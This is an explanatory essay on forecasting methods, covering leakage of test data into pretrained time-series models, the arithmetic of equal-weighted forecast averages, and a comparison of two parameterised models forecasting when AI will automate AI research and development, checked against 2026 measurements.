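These results probably favor the pretrained models in one respect. Jerome and Simon limited the data used to fit the classical methods, but the pretrained models could also use earlier data, up to their own limits, for each forecast. The town has no earlier data for them to use.

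### Leaked test data

Developers collect training data from the same public archives that supply the tests, so a pretrained model may have been trained on the data used to test it. Ebrahim and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 6 per cent of 401 datasets used to test 22 such models had never appeared in any model's training data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a less obvious kind of leakage, in which the training data include a related series from the same dates as the test data. For example, a model tested on one country's economy in 2020 may have learned about the effects of the pandemic from another country's data.

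*fev-bench* (2025), a collection of forecasting tests, relies on developers to report such overlaps, because nobody has a dependable way to detect them. In the two safer designs it describes, organisers either keep the test data secret or collect forecasts before the outcomes exist, which may mean waiting months for a result. Even when the outcomes are new, the type of series may be one the model saw in training, and *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) argues that testing on later data does not remove this familiarity.

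The size of the effect is uncertain. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) cite an experiment in which training a small network with related series from the same dates changed its error by about 12 per cent. In their own study, they compared American rain gauges whose records were in the Chronos models' training files with neighbouring gauges whose records were not, over the same years. After adjusting for how hard each gauge was to forecast, they put the advantage of the included gauges below 5.2 per cent, or 5.7 per cent after allowing for storms that hit several gauges.

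The advantage may be so small because Chronos probably saw each day of these records only about once in training. When Yang and colleagues inserted copies of series into the training data of several models, most models needed between 8 and 80 exposures before they forecast those series detectably better. Series that developers repeat often could therefore give models a larger advantage. The 5.2 per cent limit also applies to the models' training loss on one kind of data, not directly to the error of a sales or epidemic forecast.

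An effect of this size could account for the 5 or 6 per cent advantage on 24-month M4 series. But TimesFM-3 also did well on short simulated series, which could not have leaked, and Chronos-Bolt did badly on the M4 series even though it may have been trained on the earlier years of those series. Some of the advantage on short series is therefore probably real. Leakage is a bigger problem in tests on old epidemics. A pretrained model tested on a COVID-19 wave from 2021 may have been trained on the same wave in a neighbouring country, and its score would then be a poor guide to how well it would forecast the town's new outbreak.

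### Why averaging works

In M4, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of other methods, and the top three in M5 all used equal-weighted averages. Ensembles also did well in the outbreak contests. Suppose a forecaster has m unbiased forecasts whose errors each have variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average's error contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, all divided by m²:

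variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

If five forecasts each have an error variance of 100, their average has a variance of 20 when the errors are independent, 60 when their correlation is 0.5 and 92 when it is 0.9. At a correlation of 0.5, the typical error falls from 10 to 7.7. Adding more forecasts could not lower it below 7.1, because averaging does not remove the error that the forecasts share.

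Forecasts usually differ in accuracy, so it seems sensible to give the better ones more weight. Suppose two forecasts have typical errors of 10 and 12, with a correlation of 0.5. Their error variances are 100 and 144 and their covariance is 60. Equal weights give an average with a variance of (100 + 144 + 2 × 60)/4 = 91, already lower than that of the better forecast. The best weight for the first forecast is:

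w = (144 − 60)/(100 + 144 − 2 × 60) = 0.68

This lowers the variance to 87.1. But the forecaster has to estimate w from past errors, and estimating any parameter adds about the remaining variance divided by n, the number of past forecasts. With ten past forecasts, the total is about 87.1 + 8.7 = 95.8, which is worse than with equal weights. Estimating the weight helps only after about 22 past forecasts, and combining five models would require estimating four weights. The town's forecaster has four past one-week errors and should use equal weights or none at all.

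Published comparisons are consistent with this arithmetic. Green and Armstrong read a 1989 review of 209 studies as showing that forecasters cannot rely on complex weighting to beat a plain average, and Makridakis reached the same conclusion. The runner-up in M4 used calculated weights, but learned them from a very large number of series, which makes weights as easy to estimate as any other shared parameter. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, found that choosing a separate method for each series works best when the methods' relative performance is stable over time.

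An equal-weighted average is less accurate than the better forecast alone when the other forecast is much worse. If the second forecast's typical error were 30 instead of 12, the average would have a variance of 325, compared with 100 for the better forecast. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging two forecasts improves on the better one only if the other's typical error is no more than about 30 per cent larger. On the simulated series of Ebrahim and colleagues, an average of three classical methods was less accurate overall than one of the three, automatic ARIMA, because another sometimes failed badly.

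A less accurate model can still improve an average if its errors are different. In the example with typical errors of 10 and 12, the second forecast should get some weight as long as the correlation between the errors is below 10/12, or 0.83. An SIR model and a growth curve fitted to the same ten counts will share the errors caused by late reports. An agent-based model that takes most of its values from contact surveys may share fewer of these errors, so including it could improve the average even if it is slightly less accurate on its own.

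### A simulator with one series

The contests give the town's forecaster good reason to test any simulator against exponential smoothing or a plain average before she relies on it. In M5, about 92 per cent of teams failed to beat exponential smoothing, even with more than five years of daily data. She can't treat that percentage as the probability that her simulator will fail, however, because the contestants mostly fitted statistical patterns, whereas she can take parameters from medical studies and surveys. She also can't use Green and Armstrong's 27 per cent to estimate how much accuracy she would lose, since almost none of their evidence comes from simulators of this kind.

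The success of the winning machine-learning methods does not show that many parameters can be fitted to ten weekly totals, because those methods fitted shared parameters to thousands of series. A simulator's builders could, however, generate thousands of artificial outbreaks and train a network on them, much as TimesFM-3's training data included synthetic series. The network would then learn any errors in the simulator's rules.

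A simulator has the most to offer when a known change, such as the reopening of the town's schools, has no precedent in the data. The contests provide the least evidence about this situation because their series mostly continue old patterns, and M5's promotions and holidays had all occurred many times before.

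## Two models of AI progress with 33 and 8 parameters

People who forecast when AI will take over the work of developing better AI have even less data to calibrate on than the town's health office. AI has not done this yet, so they have no past outcome to learn from, only a few short data series on AI capabilities. Two forecasting models from the winter of 2025–26 address this question. One has 33 parameters, and the other is a deliberate simplification of it with eight.

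### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released the larger model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the future into three stages. In the first, AI takes over more and more coding until it could replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone called Automated Coder. In the second, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments, until a Superhuman AI Researcher makes human AI researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself, possibly as far as superintelligence.

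The model uses equations to describe a leading AI company as a whole, with no individual agents. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Increasing effective compute lets AI do more of the coding and improves its research taste. Both speed up research, which makes the software more efficient and raises effective compute further.

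The forecast relies mainly on a series of time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. The evidence for long horizons is limited. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. The upper confidence limit for one leading system, Claude Opus 4.5, was 2.3 times its estimated horizon.

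To turn this series into a date, the forecasters must guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. Their typical guess is about 125 years of human work, far beyond anything METR can test. They must also guess whether each doubling of the horizon will be easier than the last, how quickly research taste improves, and how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour. They say that only some of the parameter values have an empirical basis and call the rest "intuitive guesses". These guesses serve as priors, and the data can revise few of them.

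### Kwa's smaller model

Thomas Kwa published the eight-parameter alternative in February 2026, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has two main equations. The first gives f, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do:

f = 1/(1 + (E₅₀/CS)^v)

Here C is computing power, S is software efficiency, and E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The parameter v determines how quickly f rises as effective compute grows. The second equation gives the growth of software efficiency:

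growth rate of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

L is the amount of human labour. People work only on tasks that AI cannot do, so when AI can do half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much labour. The exponents α and ζ determine how much research benefits from extra labour and computing power, and β determines how quickly improvements become harder to find.

Kwa made three assumptions that tend to delay automation. The model adds no separate acceleration to time horizons, and software efficiency instead starts out growing fivefold a year. The share of tasks that AI does approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it. Extra work on one task also cannot make up for too little work on another, so the tasks left to people slow overall progress. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the project and describes the parameter values as educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around. The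 median forecast is that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research and development by late 2032.

A much shorter calculation gives nearly the same date as the simulation. Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year at first, so effective compute grows 13-fold. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI could do 37.5 per cent of the tasks in January 2026 and needs about two million times more effective compute to do 99 per cent. At 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The simulation gives a later date because growth in labour and computing power slows and improvements get harder, which more than offsets the help from automation. Most of the forecast therefore depends on three guesses: the starting share, the growth rate and v.

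### Different milestones and different aims

The larger model gave a median date of late 2030 for Automated Coder when run with the parameter values of Eli Lifland, one of its authors. Lifland's own forecast was later, mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown faults in the model and possible shortages of training data. This adjustment is a judgemental version of a model discrepancy term. His forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10 per cent chance of one after 2085.

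The mid-2032 and late 2032 forecasts are close together but refer to different events. An Automated Coder does all the coding but may still need people to direct the research. Kwa's forecast is for the automation of 99 per cent of all AI research and development, which is closer to a Superhuman AI Researcher, except that people still do the last 1 per cent. The forecasts are also not independent, since Kwa started from the larger model and reused some of the guesses in it. If those guesses are wrong, both forecasts will probably be wrong in the same direction.

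Kwa argues that a complex model can be more accurate but is harder to understand, more sensitive to its assumptions and more prone to overfitting. Overfitting in the usual sense is a minor risk here, because neither model estimates many parameters from a data series. The larger risks are the input error that Alonso describes and the temptation to adjust guesses until the output looks right.

AI Futures uses a detailed model because a straight extrapolation of time horizons omits things it expects to matter. Investment or chip production may slow, AI may speed up its own development, and doublings may become easier. Writing these down as equations also lets readers see the assumptions and replace the ones they reject. The larger model can represent a company with no human researchers left, and a feedback loop in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of capability faster than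 the last. It can therefore forecast the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence, which Lifland's version put at under a year in 26 per cent of simulations. Kwa's model has no separate research taste and cannot make that forecast, as Kwa acknowledges.

### The few parameters that matter

In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, only β and v have large effects on the date. In the short calculation, AI reaches 99 per cent after three years at the fast end of v's range and after more than eight at the slow end. According to Kwa, one parameter in the larger model can move the median date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter determines how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before.

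That parameter was in dispute before either model existed. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario accompanied by an earlier timelines model. Two months later the blogger titotal argued in a long critique that this model had very little empirical support, and that several curves could fit the same few time horizons and then diverge.

Suppose the time horizon is five hours at the end of 2025, after four doublings in 22 months. One curve has a constant doubling time of 5.5 months. Another has the same start and end points, but each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Between those points the curves never differ by more than 16 per cent, which is much less than the uncertainty in a single system's horizon. But the first curve reaches 125 working years in early 2033, and the second in autumn 2028.

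AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejects most of the criticisms but thanks titotal for finding a few mistakes. In an earlier reply, the project had conceded that its choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary. It argues for some acceleration on the grounds that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, making the time horizon infinite. This is a reasonable argument that the curve must bend upwards at some point, but it does not establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is, and the forecast date depends on both.

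Kwa's model has the same problem. It replaces the disputed curve with an S-shaped curve for automation, which Kwa chose partly because it was the simplest option. Other S-shaped curves could match the early years but approach 99 per cent much earlier or much later. Kwa's model has no parameter for the choice of curve, so its range of dates omits this uncertainty. The irrigation modellers likewise got a narrower range by picking one equation.

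Kwa's better argument is that forecasters could measure uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up developers' work, instead of inferring it from time horizons. Lifland doubted that this would narrow the forecast much. But by August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons to predict when Automated Coder will arrive, and said their favourite method used coding uplift. They adopted the kind of data Kwa had recommended but kept their detailed model.

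### Observations from 2026

Time horizons have grown faster than the larger model assumed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public systems on new, harder tasks. The AI Futures Project had estimated a doubling time of 5.5 months in December 2025 and reduced it to between 4 and 4.5 months in the spring, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If the doubling time is 3.6 months instead of 5.5, the constant-doubling curve reaches the 125-year horizon two and a half years earlier.

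The doubling time is also more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in only about four months. These results don't test Kwa's model, which doesn't forecast time horizons.

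Both models forecast how much AI speeds up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at one leading company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7.

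Even the most aggressive version of the larger model, with parameters chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo in August, gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up software progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. Kwa's model probably gave this an even lower chance, since the middle of its ranges implies a speed-up of about 1.2, and reaching 1.8 requires the fast end of every relevant range at once. But the comparison is hardly fair, because Kwa deliberately chose cautious assumptions and set the ranges six months before Kokotajlo's August version.

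The observation itself is uncertain, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, the bottom of METR's range, and AI had caused the same share of the acceleration, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.2, and Kwa's mid-range values would be about right.

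Different parameter values can also produce the same speed-up. In Kwa's model, a factor of 1.7 could mean that AI does 92 per cent of the tasks and labour has a mid-range effect on research, or that AI does 78 per cent and labour has the largest effect Kwa allows. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year and v is mid-range, AI would reach 99 per cent of tasks in 2.4 years in the first case and 3.7 in the second. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar point about the links from capability to research labour, from labour to total research effort, and from effort back to capability. Anyone who doubts that AI's labour caused the faster progress has to conclude that research effort produces more progress than expected.

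Lifland and colleagues responded to the surprise with both kinds of model. They made several simple extrapolations, and they also kept only those simulations of the full model that matched the estimated speed-up. Their median or central dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher were:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of AI's help, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
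| Levels of task automation at Anthropic, extended | Late 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on a capability index, extended | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, matched to a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date partly because it includes further acceleration from automation, which the simple extrapolations leave out. But its result comes from simulations that the authors had thought very unlikely three months earlier. Filtering changes only the parameter values, and the authors are still asking whether the equations were at fault. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

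The forecasts have almost returned to their original dates. The *AI 2027* model put the median for a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. The more detailed model of December 2025 put full coding automation three to five years later, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes more of the change in views to better modelling than to new evidence. In the November update, all the forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If that happens, the older model will have given a better date than its replacement. This would not vindicate the curve that titotal criticised, because a badly supported assumption can still produce a good date.

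Even then, the date would be a single outcome. If one model had given a 20 per cent chance to the year it happened and the other 5 per cent, the ratio of 4 would favour the first model, but strong evidence conventionally requires a ratio of 20. Kwa considers a test on data from before 2026 infeasible because AI did little of the research before 2025. With f close to zero, v has almost no effect on past progress, and α affects it only through the growth in human labour.

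Forecasters could learn more from quantities that both models predict and that change every few months, such as the share of research tasks AI can do. Kwa suggests estimating this share from trials in which developers work with and without AI, and from records of AI systems at work. Repeating these measurements every quarter would allow a rolling out-of-sample test, which neither model has had.
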